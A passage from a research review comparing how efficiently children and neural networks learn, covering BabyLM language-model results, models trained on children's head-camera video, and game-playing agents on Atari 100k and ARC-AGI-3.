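GPT-2 was above chance on all four rules after 10 million words, and putting the direct examples back made no consistent difference. Yang and colleagues conclude that a network can pick up these rules from indirect evidence. GPT-2's scores are consistent with that, but the counting model did almost as well on average, and better on questions, so a score slightly above chance doesn't show that a model recognizes a sentence's structure. The results for islands and reflexives are stronger evidence, because there GPT-2 outscored the counting model and improved with more text.

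In the studies that Yang and colleagues cite, children's accuracy on questions rose from 38% before the age of about four and a half to 80% after it, and their accuracy on reflexives rose from 58% at four to 89% at six. GPT-2, by contrast, did no better on questions when trained on ten times as much text. The children's percentages aren't directly comparable with the models', because the children acted out sentences or produced their own.

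Small models also tend towards rules based on word order in other tests. Bazin and colleagues report that two networks trained on about 10 million words from conversations with children followed the structural rule for questions in only 26% and 15% of cases. Another test measures whether models generalise by grammar or by surface features, with 0 meaning no preference and 1 a consistent preference for grammar. ELC-BERT scored -0.01 after training on 10 million words and 0.10 after 100 million.

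Scores in the contest have not improved much on GPT-BERT's since. In 2025, the best Strict entry scored 58.4 on language tasks, against 63.0 for the best version of GPT-BERT under the new ten-pass limit. The Strict-Small winner beat GPT-BERT by one point, using a method that chose which words to hide by how hard they were to predict. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best scores on minimal pairs on 6 May 2026, months before that year's workshop, were 80.75% for English (from a model in the Strict track), 81.70% for Dutch and 78.60% for Chinese. Each language has its own test, so these figures don't show which language is easiest to learn. The English score is below the 86% that GPT-BERT reached in 2024 without a limit on passes.

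### Making the text more like a child's

Many entrants have tried to close the gap by making the model's experience more like a child's. The most popular idea is a curriculum that moves from simple sentences to harder ones. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) mentions one such method that worked in the first contest, but ordering the text by sentence length, vocabulary or grammatical complexity has not consistently improved results. Ordering it by how each piece affects the model's predictions has worked better, though no one claims that this resembles how parents talk to children.

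Training on speech addressed to children has not reliably helped either. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children scored 0.61 on BLiMP, the same as those trained on an equal amount of Wikipedia. In the most encouraging result, which is older, a small model called BabyBERTa trained on 5 million words of speech to children matched a standard model trained on 30 billion words, but the test, Zorro, uses only words common in such speech.

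Yang and colleagues found that models trained on the kind of text children encounter did better on PoSH-BENCH than models trained on Wikipedia. The advantage comes mostly from the rule for "wanna", a word that hardly ever appears in Wikipedia. On average across the other three rules, the Wikipedia models did about as well when trained on 10 million words, slightly better at 30 and 50 million, and worse only at 100 million.

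The benefit of talking to children may lie in the exchange rather than in the sentences, but a model trained on dialogue did poorly on grammar. Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, trained a model on 10 million words of three-turn exchanges between children and the adults around them. It scored 56% on BLiMP, against 72% for a standard model. It was better at telling a child's real reply from a random one (64% against 58%), and fine-tuning on such choices raised that score to 68%. None of the fine-tuning methods improved its grammar, including several that rewarded it for answering as a larger model would. The 2025 contest also had a track in which a larger model could correct or score the learner's sentences, but no entry in it did better than those in the Strict track.

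Adding pictures has been no more successful. No entry in 2024 beat the organisers' own models trained on images and captions, and neither did the only entry in 2025. A paper in the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* confirms that models trained with images tend to do worse on tests of language alone.

These experiments show that children's input does not make today's networks learn grammar the way children do. The input may still matter to children, because the experiments reproduced it only roughly. A captioned photograph leaves out much of what a child experiences in a kitchen when somebody asks for the spoon, and a program that scores stories gives very different feedback from a parent's.

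### Why children might need less

In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, Michael Frank (2023) estimated that the models receive three to five orders of magnitude more language input than children. He suggested three explanations for how children learn from so much less, which could all be true. Evolution may have given infants useful expectations or a brain organised to learn quickly. Children also connect words with what they see, hear and touch. And much of what they hear comes from people interacting with them, often in simplified language. Frank added that children may seem to need less data partly because they are tested on easy, well-supported tasks, while models are tested on hard ones.

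In *Constructing language*, Rowland, Westermann and colleagues (2025) put more weight on development. They argue that children build up a language gradually from what they hear, as active participants in conversation, and that children's ability to learn changes as they grow.

The contest results count against the idea that simplified language alone is enough, since speech to children and ordered curricula help models less than they would if that were true. Blind children acquire language too, so sight can't be essential to grammar. It is harder to tell how much the other senses contribute, because no BabyLM entry had anything like a child's non-verbal experience.

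Yang and colleagues tested whether built-in expectations help a network learn grammar by giving three versions of it different biases. They trained one on strings of nested brackets before it saw any English, to prepare it for clauses inside clauses. They steered another towards connections that match the grammatical structure of each sentence. They limited the third's use of distant words, to imitate a young child's limited memory, and relaxed the limit during training. The structural bias helped most on broad tests of grammar, followed by the memory limit. On PoSH-BENCH the gains were small and patchy. The structural bias helped with questions and reflexives, while the brackets and the memory limit together helped with islands. Children may have several such biases working together, or one that nobody has thought to build into a network.

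In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Frank (2026) analysed parents' reports of which words 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese could say. In the fitted model, the odds that a child says a given word grow with age raised to a power κ. If every hour of listening helped equally, κ would be 1, and a child 10% older would have 10% better odds. The estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, and even at 10.6, a child 10% older has odds 2.7 times as high.

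Frank also trained GPT-2 models on increasing amounts of speech to children, up to 24 million words. The models' κ stayed close to 1. They improved at a steady rate, whereas a child seems to learn more and more from each additional word.

This would explain why a child can end up so far ahead after a modest amount of input, but not what causes the acceleration. One possible cause is that children's memory and processing speed improve as they mature. Another is that they use the language they already have to interpret what they hear. The experiment by Smith and colleagues supports the second idea, since toddlers who had learned to attend to shape went on to learn object names faster. Parents' reports also reflect how well a child can pronounce words, so some of the acceleration may be in speaking rather than learning. The data are about vocabulary, so we don't yet know whether grammar speeds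 up in the same way.

### What follows for innate grammar

The scores support Bazin and colleagues, who reject the claim by some linguists and psychologists that language models have refuted Chomsky's argument. Models trained on a child's amount of text score below people on BLiMP and do much worse on the constructions that the argument is about. The models that master those constructions were trained on far more text. GPT-5.4, for example, scored above 90% in all nine subcategories of PoSH-BENCH. This shows that a network can learn the rules without anyone building them in, but Chomsky's argument is about learning them from little data.

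The argument has not been confirmed either, as Bazin and colleagues stress. It assumes that no general-purpose learner could learn grammar from a child's input, and the failure of a few dozen small networks can't establish that. With 100 million words of training text, switching from GPT-2 to GPT-BERT raised the BLiMP score from 0.75 to 0.86 without adding any rules of grammar. There is no reason to think that GPT-BERT is the best possible learner. Later work on training with a fixed body of text and unlimited computation has found further gains.

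The result with filtered text also weakens the second step of the argument. GPT-2's progress on reflexives and islands did not depend on direct examples of the rules, so other kinds of sentences must carry some of the information. Defenders of innate grammar can reply that children extract much more from the same sentences, and that this needs explaining. But a better general learning method could explain it, and the one strongly grammatical bias that Yang and colleagues built in did not close the gap.

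## Learning words and physical scenes from video filmed by children

The BabyLM models learned mainly from text, which leaves out what a child sees while people talk. To capture this, researchers have put small cameras on young children's heads and trained networks on the recordings, called egocentric video because they show roughly what the wearer sees. So far, networks have learned much more from this video about motion, depth and objects than about what words mean.

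### What the cameras recorded

*SAYCam* (Sullivan, Mei and colleagues, 2021) describes video recorded by three children, one in Australia and two in the United States. Sam, Alice and Asa wore a camera for about two hours a week, starting when they were between six and eight months old. Sam and Alice continued until about two and a half, and Asa until two. The recordings total about 500 hours, 221 of them from Sam, and include meals, walks, play and reading. The sample is narrow because all three were only children at the time and their mothers were psychologists.

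BabyView is newer and larger. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) used a release with 868 hours of video from 34 children. Most of it comes from children between five months and three years old at home, and about 100 hours come from three- to five-year-olds at a preschool.

Both collections cover a small part of a childhood. Aw and colleagues assume that a young child is awake for 10 hours a day. At that rate, two years contain about 7,300 waking hours, and Sam's recordings cover 3% of them. All of BabyView amounts to less than three months of one child's waking hours. Sullivan and colleagues describe a child's visual experience up to the age of two and a half as two orders of magnitude larger than their dataset. But at 10 hours a day, that experience comes to about 9,100 hours, 18 times the whole dataset and 41 times Sam's share.

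### Sixty-one hours of Sam's life

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Vong and colleagues trained a model on 61 hours of Sam's video, less than 1% of his waking time over the two years. They paired what people said to Sam with frames from about the same moment. The model consists of two networks trained together, one that turns a frame into a list of numbers and one that turns an utterance into a list of the same length. Their contrastive training makes the two lists more similar when the frame and the utterance were paired and less similar when they weren't.

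Suppose the model has to match a frame with one of four utterances. The frame's similarity is 0.3 to the right utterance and 0.2 to each of the others. The method calculates exp(s/τ) for each similarity s, then divides each result by their total to get probabilities. With the constant τ set to 0.07, as in a later replication, the right utterance gets a probability of 58%. If training raises the right utterance's similarity to 0.4, its probability rises to 85%. The method also works in the other direction, matching an utterance with one of several frames.

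A single pair gives little evidence of which thing a word names, because a frame that shows a ball may also show a rug, a table and somebody's hands. Over many pairs, balls appear more often with "ball" than with other words, so training moves the word's list of numbers towards those of frames that show balls. The frame network had already been trained on Sam's video without the speech, through self-supervised learning, in which the right answers come from the data and people don't have to label anything.

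In the test, the model was given a word and had to choose which of four frames showed the thing named. It was right 61.6% of the time on 22 common words, where guessing would give 25%. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on a huge collection of captioned web images, scored 66.7%. Ambiguous categories such as "floor" and "hand" were hard even for CLIP, perhaps because floors and hands also appear in many of the frames counted as wrong answers.

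Sam's experience might still have been unusual, and the test frames came from the same set of videos as the training frames. In *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, Vong and Lake addressed both concerns by transcribing all of SAYCam with speech-recognition software. A model trained only on other videos of Sam scored 57.1% on the original test, about the same as the 56.9% from training on the original videos with automatic transcripts. Training on both sets of videos, with about 3.5 times the original data, raised the score only to 63.2%. CLIP did only slightly better, so the test may leave little room for improvement.

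Vong and Lake then trained a separate model on each child's video. One test covered 41 words and used frames from the same child's recordings. Another covered 60 words and used photographs of objects on a white background. Guessing would be right 25% of the time on either test. The table also gives the number of closely matching pairs in the training data, meaning pairs of a frame and an utterance whose CLIP similarity score was above a set threshold.

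| Child | Closely matching pairs | Frames from the same child | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam | 9,320 | 51% | 36–37% |
| Asa | 3,514 | 49% | 28% |
| Alice | 3,223 | 43% | 30% |

Vong and Lake conclude that the approach is robust and that its success depends on the number of closely matching pairs. Alice's parents, for instance, often discussed something out of view in her recordings. The ranking on the children's own frames fits this explanation, but three children are too few to establish it. Sam's model had more than two and a half times as many matching pairs as Asa's but scored only two points higher, even though some of Sam's test frames came from videos used in training.

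"Robust" seems too strong given the scores on photographs. If a model either identifies the right answer or guesses among the four choices, a score of 61.6% means it identifies 49% of the answers, 37% means 16%, and 28% means 4%. Much of what the networks learned was therefore how a ball or a spoon looks in one family's home. A child who knows the word "ball" can usually also recognise one in a picture book.

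### How often speech matches the view

Contrastive training depends on people talking about what the child can see. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*, measured how often this happens in 325 hours of speech from the families of 19 BabyView children. They used CLIP to score how well each utterance matched the frames recorded during it, and kept the highest score. To check the scores, they asked 80 adults to match utterances with frames, and the adults were right more often when CLIP's score was high.

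On average, 12.64% of utterances closely matched something in view, though some families were near 8% and others near 16%. Much of the remaining speech was between adults or about absent things, such as the cows a child would see on a trip to Ohio. The true share of useful speech is probably higher, because CLIP ignores the edges of each picture and Tan and colleagues counted only frames recorded during the utterance. They therefore missed things that appeared soon afterwards, such as a ball that came into view two seconds later.

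*EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026) compared BabyView with other kinds of training data. The researchers used CLIP to score how well each utterance matched its own video frame, then shuffled the utterances and scored the random pairs. They compared the two sets of scores using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The divergence was 0.012 for BabyView and 0.916 for captioned photographs.

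A value 76 times as high does not mean that captions match their pictures 76 times as often as speech matches a child's view. In an idealised dataset, some utterances would match perfectly, the rest would be no better than random, and CLIP could always tell the difference. A value of 0.012 would then mean that about 2% of utterances match, and 0.916 that nearly 98% do. The result also depends on the model that does the scoring. A newer model that can process video raises BabyView's value to 0.059, which would mean that about 11% of utterances match, close to Tan and colleagues' figure.

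Lin and colleagues next trained two families of models on similar amounts of each kind of data. CLIP+ uses contrastive training, with extra training tasks to keep its picture and text networks working well. LLaVA learns to generate the text that goes with a picture. The test has about 3,700 questions on nouns, adjectives and eight kinds of sentence, and guessing would score 50%. Its vocabulary comes from each model's own training data, so models are not penalised for words missing from that data.

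| Training data | Match between pictures and words | CLIP+ | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyView | 0.012 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Video from adults' head cameras | 0.017 | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional video | 0.193 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned photographs | 0.916 | 66.5% | 61.9% |

Neither model family learned much from the child video, but both did clearly better than chance with captions. Even then, both scored well below the 79% to 93% achieved by off-the-shelf models trained on far more data.

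Lin and colleagues tested whether the matching itself caused the difference by giving some of the photographs the wrong captions. CLIP+ fell from 66.5% to 65.9% with a quarter of the captions shuffled, 64.6% with half, 61.2% with three quarters and 48.8% with all of them. LLaVA fell faster and was at chance once three quarters were wrong. Some matching is clearly necessary. But CLIP+ did better with only a quarter of the captions correct than it did with instructional video, where about a third of the speech matches the picture by the idealised calculation. The quality and variety of the pictures probably matter too, and so may the length of the utterances, which average 5 words in BabyView and 10 in the captions.

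These results look worse than Vong and colleagues' 61.6%, but that score came from a different test, which used very common words in a familiar home. On nouns and adjectives alone, CLIP+ scored 53.4% after training on BabyView. If it guessed the answers it hadn't learned, it had learned about 7% of them, which is within the range of 4% to 16% that Vong and Lake's models reached on photographs.

*Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes* (2023) found that when text was scarce, models trained on pictures and text learned some aspects of word meaning more efficiently than models trained on text alone. The advantage disappeared with more text. It also depended on limiting how much the models could learn from the way words occur together, because they had trouble combining that information with the pictures, which children evidently manage to do.

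### Predicting the second of two frames

Aw and colleagues ignored the speech in BabyView and trained a network on the pictures alone. They call it the Zero-shot World Model, because it can do several visual tasks without having received a single example of them. Training works like this:

1. Take two frames from a video, between 150 and 450 milliseconds apart.
2. Divide each frame into 1,024 small square patches.
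3. Give the network the whole first frame and a random 10% of the patches from the second.
4. Have the network predict the second frame, then adjust its parameters to reduce the squared error in the pixels.

The first frame shows what everything looks like, and the few patches from the second show how things have moved. If a cup slides to the left, one patch with part of its handle in the new position is enough to place the whole cup, provided the network has learned that cups move in one piece. In tests on other videos, revealing just 1% of the patches cut the error by 65%, and revealing 10% cut it by about 90%. (Aw and colleagues measured the error only on patches that they never revealed.)

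After training, the researchers keep the network's parameters fixed. They get an answer from the network by making a small change to its input and comparing the new prediction with the old one.

To measure motion, they mark a point in the first frame with a white dot and run the network twice, with and without the dot. The point has moved to where the two predictions differ most. To judge depth, they do the same with two pictures taken at the same instant by cameras side by side. A point twice as far away shifts half as much between the two pictures.

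To find an object, they put a patch of it in a new position in the second frame and have the network predict the rest of the frame. They keep the corners of the picture unchanged to indicate that the camera hasn't moved. The network predicts that the rest of the object moves with the patch, so the pixels that move belong to the object. They repeat this in eight directions and combine the results.

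The same approach works for simple physics. When Aw and colleagues show the network where a hand has moved to, it predicts what happens to the objects on the table.

### Results from many children and from one

The table gives results for the smaller, 170-million-parameter version of the network. One copy was trained on BabyView and another on about 7,000 hours of more varied video, mostly from the internet and research datasets. The last column gives the best score among models that were trained with human labels or known answers and received the same two frames, or a single picture for objects.

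| Task | BabyView, 868 hours | Varied video, 7,000 hours | Trained with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion: points located correctly | 61.6% | 71.3% | 62.5% |
| Depth: pairs put in the right order | 94.2% | 98.1% | 100% |
| Objects: overlap with the true outline (1 is perfect) | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.62 |

Training on eight times as much video, which was also much more varied, helped most with motion and only a little with objects. The network trained on children's video also did about as well as specialised systems, although some of the comparisons favour it. It judged depth from two pictures, while most of the specialised systems used one, and the one that also used two made no mistakes. One of the specialised systems for motion normally follows a point through a whole video, and it scored 74.5% when given the whole video.

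Aw and colleagues made their own physics test from 100 pairs of pictures. It covers five questions, such as whether an object moves when another pushes it and whether it falls when its support disappears. A prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real outcome than to the starting picture, which is a lenient standard. The network trained on BabyView was right 94% of the time. V-JEPA2, another self-supervised video model, scored 96% when trained on its usual data but only 37% when trained on BabyView.

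Both networks were trained on the same video filmed by children, so much of the difference must come from the training method. However, Aw and colleagues trained V-JEPA2 with its default settings and devised the procedure for testing it, so V-JEPA2 might do better with the same video if someone worked on improving it.

They also trained their network on 132 hours of video from one child, recorded between the ages of 9 and 30 months. This version did about as well on most tasks as the one trained on video from all 34 children. The 132 hours add up to only 13 waking days, but they were spread over 21 months, so they probably contain more variety than 13 days in a row.

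Children experience their lives in order and only once, whereas networks usually train on shuffled data. If a network trains on one period after another, later training tends to overwrite what it learned earlier. Aw and colleagues therefore trained a network on the one child's clips a single time in order of age, shuffling them only within periods of 5 minutes, 30 minutes or a day. This network did about as well as the shuffled one on every task, so repeated passes, which complicate the count for the BabyLM models, don't explain the result.

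How the method hides patches matters more than which children's video it trains on. Aw and colleagues tried hiding 90% of both frames. They also tried hiding 45% of both, which reveals as much in total as the standard method but splits the visible patches evenly between the frames. They also tested the standard network with a simpler procedure that looks for the most similar patch in the other frame.

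| Hidden in training | How they got the answer | Motion | Depth | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the second frame | Changing the input | 61.6% | 94.2% | 0.50 |
| 90% of the second frame | Matching similar patches | 52.6% | 87.2% | 0.42 |
| 90% of both frames | Changing the input | 54.2% | 71.8% | 0.48 |
| 45% of both frames | Changing the input | 48.2% | 73.8% | 0.21 |

When more than half of both frames is visible, the network can fill many gaps from nearby patches, so it relies less on working out how things moved. In the standard method, the few visible patches carry nearly all the information about motion, so altering one clearly changes the prediction.

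### What the network cannot do

The Zero-shot World Model finds objects but doesn't name or categorize them, so it doesn't connect a cup with the word "cup" or treat two different cups as the same kind of thing. It has no memory because it works with two frames less than half a second apart, and Aw and colleagues did not test whether it represents hidden objects as still existing. It also makes only one prediction, so when several outcomes are possible, it produces a blurred average of them.

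They also point out that they have no detailed data on children to compare the network with, so they used specialised computer systems as a stand-in for human performance. The network became good at judging depth early in training and kept improving at finding objects until the end, but nobody has given infants matching tests to see whether they develop in the same order.

The most debatable limit is that people wrote the procedures for getting answers out of the network. Aw and colleagues argue that these procedures are instructions rather than examples, much like a written request to a language model. They suggest that evolution could have given children similar procedures, as brain circuits that turn predictions into a sense of depth or of separate objects. On this view, a child inherits a brain structure, a way of learning and a few short procedures, and learns everything else about the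 world from experience. They think this challenges claims that infants are born with extensive knowledge of objects and physics.

Defenders of those claims could reply that the procedures contain some of the knowledge in dispute. The procedure for finding objects assumes that an object is a region whose parts move together, and the one for depth assumes that nearer things shift more between two views. A researcher already knew what an object was, wrote that definition into the program, and chose how far and in how many directions to move the patch.

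The procedures count as a prior, but they are a small part of what the system needs. They don't specify which pixels belong to a cup, how a cup looks from behind or what happens when a hand pushes it. The network learned this from video, and with a poorer training method the same procedure found objects less than half as well. The experiment shows that a learner with a short built-in definition of an object can learn the rest from a few hundred hours of video. It doesn't show whether a child could also learn the definition, for example by reaching for things and finding out what comes away in the hand. Aw and colleagues mention learning the procedures as possible future work.

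### Why scenes were easier to learn than words

The same recording provides much more feedback for learning about physical scenes than for learning words. At 30 frames a second, Sam's 221 hours contain about 24 million frames, and nearly every one can be used to check a prediction made from the frame before it. For learning words, the recordings supplied 9,320 closely matching pairs of frames and utterances. The real difference is smaller than these numbers suggest, because neighbouring frames are almost identical, but it is still large.

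What the network learns about scenes also applies more widely than what it learns about words. Cups, shoes and toy trains all move in one piece, so each provides evidence about the others, and the same rules hold in every home. Names are arbitrary, so knowing that a ball is called "ball" does not help anyone guess what a spoon is called, and every word needs some examples of its own. This may be why one child's video was nearly as good as video from 34 children for learning about scenes, while models that had learned words from one child did worse in another child's home.

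The word learners also had far less than a child's experience of language. SAYCam contains about 1.4 million words in total, divided among three children, judging by the part that Sullivan and colleagues had transcribed. One child typically hears more than that in a year, so the failure of networks trained on these recordings doesn't show that a whole childhood of video would be too little. But more video of this kind may not be enough, since Lin and colleagues found that captions worked much better than child video when the amount of data was similar.

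Children may also learn more from each utterance. Lin and colleagues list several abilities their models lack, including connecting speech with events slightly earlier or later, following a speaker's gaze or pointing finger, and linking words with actions and their effects. When a parent says "Should I get you a fork?" in front of a closed drawer, a contrastive model gets a misleading example, but a child who knows what the parent is about to do can wait for the fork to appear. A shape bias also narrows down what a new name could mean.

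The comparison between scenes and words is also uneven because the Zero-shot World Model came with procedures designed for each task and the word learners did not. One equivalent for them would be a rule that a new word probably names the object the speaker is looking at. A word learner given that rule and the objects found by the Zero-shot World Model might need fewer examples. Aw and colleagues hope to combine their network with the language children hear.

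Even then, matching words with pictures would be only one way to learn what words mean. *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026) summarises research on children born blind, who use words such as "look" and "see", and the names of colours, appropriately from an early age. They know fewer words for things that people can see but not touch, such as the moon. They must learn the words they do know from touch, sound, other people's actions and the language itself. The networks trained on head-camera video had no access to most of these.

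## Learning an unfamiliar video game

The networks trained on head-camera video learned without acting, whereas a game player's actions affect what the player sees next. Games are useful for comparing people with machines because a computer can count every move and people can often work out a new game from the screen alone.

### Two hours per game

The standard test of sample efficiency in games is Atari 100k. It gives an agent (a program that chooses actions) 100,000 steps in each of 26 games for the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s. The agent usually starts each game with random parameters and learns from the picture and the score. Each step lasts four frames, so 100,000 steps make 400,000 frames, or 1.85 hours of play, as *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) explains. DQN, the best-known early Atari agent, used 500 times as many frames, according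 to the survey *World Models* (2026). That is more than five weeks of continuous play.

The choice of games helps the agents somewhat, because none of the 26 requires advanced exploration or memory (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026, *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*).

A point in one game isn't worth the same as a point in another, so researchers convert each result to a human-normalised score:

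(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

An agent gets 0 if it does no better than random button-pressing and 1 if it matches the human score. The human scores come from a professional player, according to *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), so 1 does not quite represent an average person's performance.

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a mean score of 2.43 and a median of 1.29 for its agent. The results on three games show why the mean is so much higher than the median.

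| Game | Random | Human | EfficientZero V2 | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400.1 | 13.8 |
| Q*bert | 163.9 | 13,455 | 16,058 | 1.2 |
| Private Eye | 24.9 | 69,571 | 99.8 | 0.001 |

The mean of these three scores is 5.0, which could be misread as five times human skill, although the agent learned almost nothing about Private Eye. An agent that fails at a game scores about one point below a human, but there is no limit to how far above a human it can score on another game. In Breakout the human scored only 29 points more than random play, so every additional 29 points raise the agent's normalised score by 1.

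Over all 26 games, Breakout, Demon Attack and Asterix account for nearly half of the agent's total. It beat the human in 15 games and lost in 11. (The published scores for individual games actually give a mean of 2.68 and a median of 1.23, slightly different from the reported averages.)

Many researchers now prefer the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results. Feigenbaum and colleagues' agent scored 0.96 on this measure. A rough calculation from EfficientZero V2's results gives about 1.3, so that older agent still seems to be ahead. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) reports a mean of 1.57 and a median of 0.71, both lower than EfficientZero V2's. EfficientZero V2 may no longer hold the record, because *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) reports the highest median and interquartile mean of the methods it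 compares.

### Practising inside a learned model

EfficientZero V2 uses model-based reinforcement learning, which means that it learns a world model and plans with it. It works like this:

1. One network turns the screen into a state, a compact list of numbers.
2. A second network, the world model, takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and the reward.
3. A third network suggests actions, and a fourth estimates a state's value, meaning how much reward is likely to follow.
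4. Before each real move, the agent considers up to eight actions and spends 16 simulated steps exploring where they lead. It then makes the most promising move.
5. The agent stores what really happened and trains the networks on it. The predicted reward should match the real one, and the predicted state should match the state computed from the real next screen. The third network learns to suggest the moves that the search preferred.
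6. The agent also goes back to stored positions and searches again with its latest model, so it can learn more from old experience.

The agent rates a simulated sequence by adding the predicted rewards to the value of the last state, with a small discount for delay. Suppose it is playing Breakout and the ball is falling to the left. In one simulation the paddle moves left, returns the ball and scores a point on the third step, and the last state has a value of 5. With a discount of 0.997 per step, the total is 0.997² × 1 + 0.997³ × 5, or about 5.9. In another simulation the paddle misses and scores nothing, and the last state has a value of 2, for a total of about 2.0. The agent moves left because that sequence has the higher total, without having to miss a real ball first.

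This only works if the model is accurate, so early in training Wang and colleagues rely more on real rewards to teach the agent how valuable a state is.

The Dreamer agents, from a group led by Danijar Hafner, train a policy (the network that chooses actions) inside their world model, and the policy then plays the real game without searching before each move. In training, Dreamer V3 starts from a remembered state, lets the policy play 15 steps inside the model, and makes the actions that led to more predicted reward more likely. Wang and colleagues suspect that 15 steps may be too many, because errors accumulate. If each predicted step had a 2% chance of a serious mistake, 26% of 15-step sequences would contain at least one. Dreamer V3's median score on Atari 100k was 0.49, well below EfficientZero V2's.

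An agent can also learn a lot from two hours of play without using a world model to plan. One such agent, BBF, reached a mean of 2.25 and a median of 0.92 in Wang and colleagues' comparison. It uses a large network and trains on its stored experience many times. Feigenbaum and colleagues improved on BBF by averaging the estimates of five such networks, but this took about eight times as much computing time.

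### Games with rare rewards

EfficientZero V2 did worst in games where points come far apart or a high-scoring playthrough takes a long time. It scored 99.8 in Private Eye, as the table shows, and 1,974 in Seaquest, against the human's 42,055. In Freeway, where the player must cross a busy road, it scored 0 against the human's 29.6.

In Freeway, the player scores a point only by getting all the way across a road. *DyMoDreamer* explains that an agent pressing random buttons will almost never do this in the time allowed. Imagined practice can't help, because a model that has never seen a reward has no basis for predicting one. *DyMoDreamer* therefore made its agent's choices much less random in Freeway, so that the agent didn't wander back and forth. A person who sees a figure beside a road is likely to try crossing.

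An agent can also learn about distant rewards from human play. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained Dreamer 4 to find diamonds in Minecraft, a building game. Reaching them takes a long chain of steps, from chopping wood to making an iron pickaxe, and can require more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 learned a world model from recordings of people playing, learned to imitate the players, and then improved its policy by practising inside the model, without playing the real game until the researchers tested it.

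Dreamer 4 found diamonds, but in fewer than 1% of its attempts. It learned from about 2,500 hours of recordings of others playing, with no practice of its own in the game, so this is a different kind of sample efficiency from Atari 100k's.

### What people bring to a new game

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey and colleagues (2018) measured how much prior knowledge helps people play an unfamiliar game. They built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids dangers, and takes a key to a door. They then made versions with the same rules but fewer familiar cues. In some, plain blocks replaced the recognisable pictures. In others, the background made it hard to tell where the objects were, or two ladders no longer looked alike.

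People finished the original game in under 2 minutes. When the researchers removed many of the cues together, people took more than 20.

The researchers also tested a reinforcement-learning agent with a built-in incentive to explore. It needed millions of actions to learn even the original game, but disguising the objects hardly slowed its learning, because it had no prior knowledge of what ladders or keys were for. It learned more slowly when things of the same kind no longer looked alike. The likely reason is a prior built into its network, which was designed to respond to a visual pattern in the same way wherever it appears.

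So prior knowledge made people at least ten times faster at this game. That speedup doesn't explain the whole gap between people and the agent, because people without the cues learned much faster than the agent did. But they still knew some useful things, such as that the arrow keys probably move something and that a move that killed them once will probably kill them again. The agent was also much less sample-efficient than today's agents.

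*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis et al., 2021) describes the opposite experiment, which gave the knowledge to a machine. The agent is built to assume that a game contains objects of various kinds, that some of them move by themselves or chase things, and that events happen when objects touch. It writes its theory of the game as a small program and revises it using Bayes' rule. If the theory doesn't yet specify what happens when the agent touches a blue square, the agent touches one to find out. It plans by running the program forward.

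The agent learned 90 Atari-style games in minutes of play and closely matched people's learning efficiency, while standard deep-learning agents needed far more experience. This is good evidence that the right priors can produce human learning speed without an unknown learning method. But Tsividis and colleagues made the problem easier by giving the agent a list of objects and their positions, so it didn't have to learn to see. The games were also written in a language built from the kinds of rules the agent considered, so the true rules were always among its candidates. People can't count on that, yet they cope with games whose rules they have never imagined.

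### Games that nobody has played before

Atari games are full of things that people recognise, and most are decades old. ARC-AGI-3, a collection of new games released in March 2026, is meant to remove both advantages. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the games as grids of 64 by 64 coloured cells, without words, numbers or recognisable pictures. The player has a few keys, can sometimes click on a cell, and must work out both the rules and the goal. The designers assume only basic knowledge of objects, geometry, physics and agents.

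The score depends on the number of actions. If people need h actions to finish a level and the machine needs a actions, the machine scores (h/a)², up to a limit slightly above 1. A machine that takes 20 actions where people take 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. Thinking between moves doesn't lower the score.

The foundation says that people can solve all the games, but it could keep a game if only two of the ten people who tried it finished every level. h is the median among people who completed the level, and leaving out those who got stuck makes the human standard harder for a machine to beat.

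When ARC-AGI-3 was released, no leading model scored above 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports similarly low scores for the next models, including 0.43% for GPT-5.5. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78%, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two very different scores for the same model.

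| Model | Kept between moves | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Its last reply | 0.50% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Notes the model chose to keep | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Its earlier reasoning, condensed when it got too long | 99.9% |

GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100% under the more generous conditions, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

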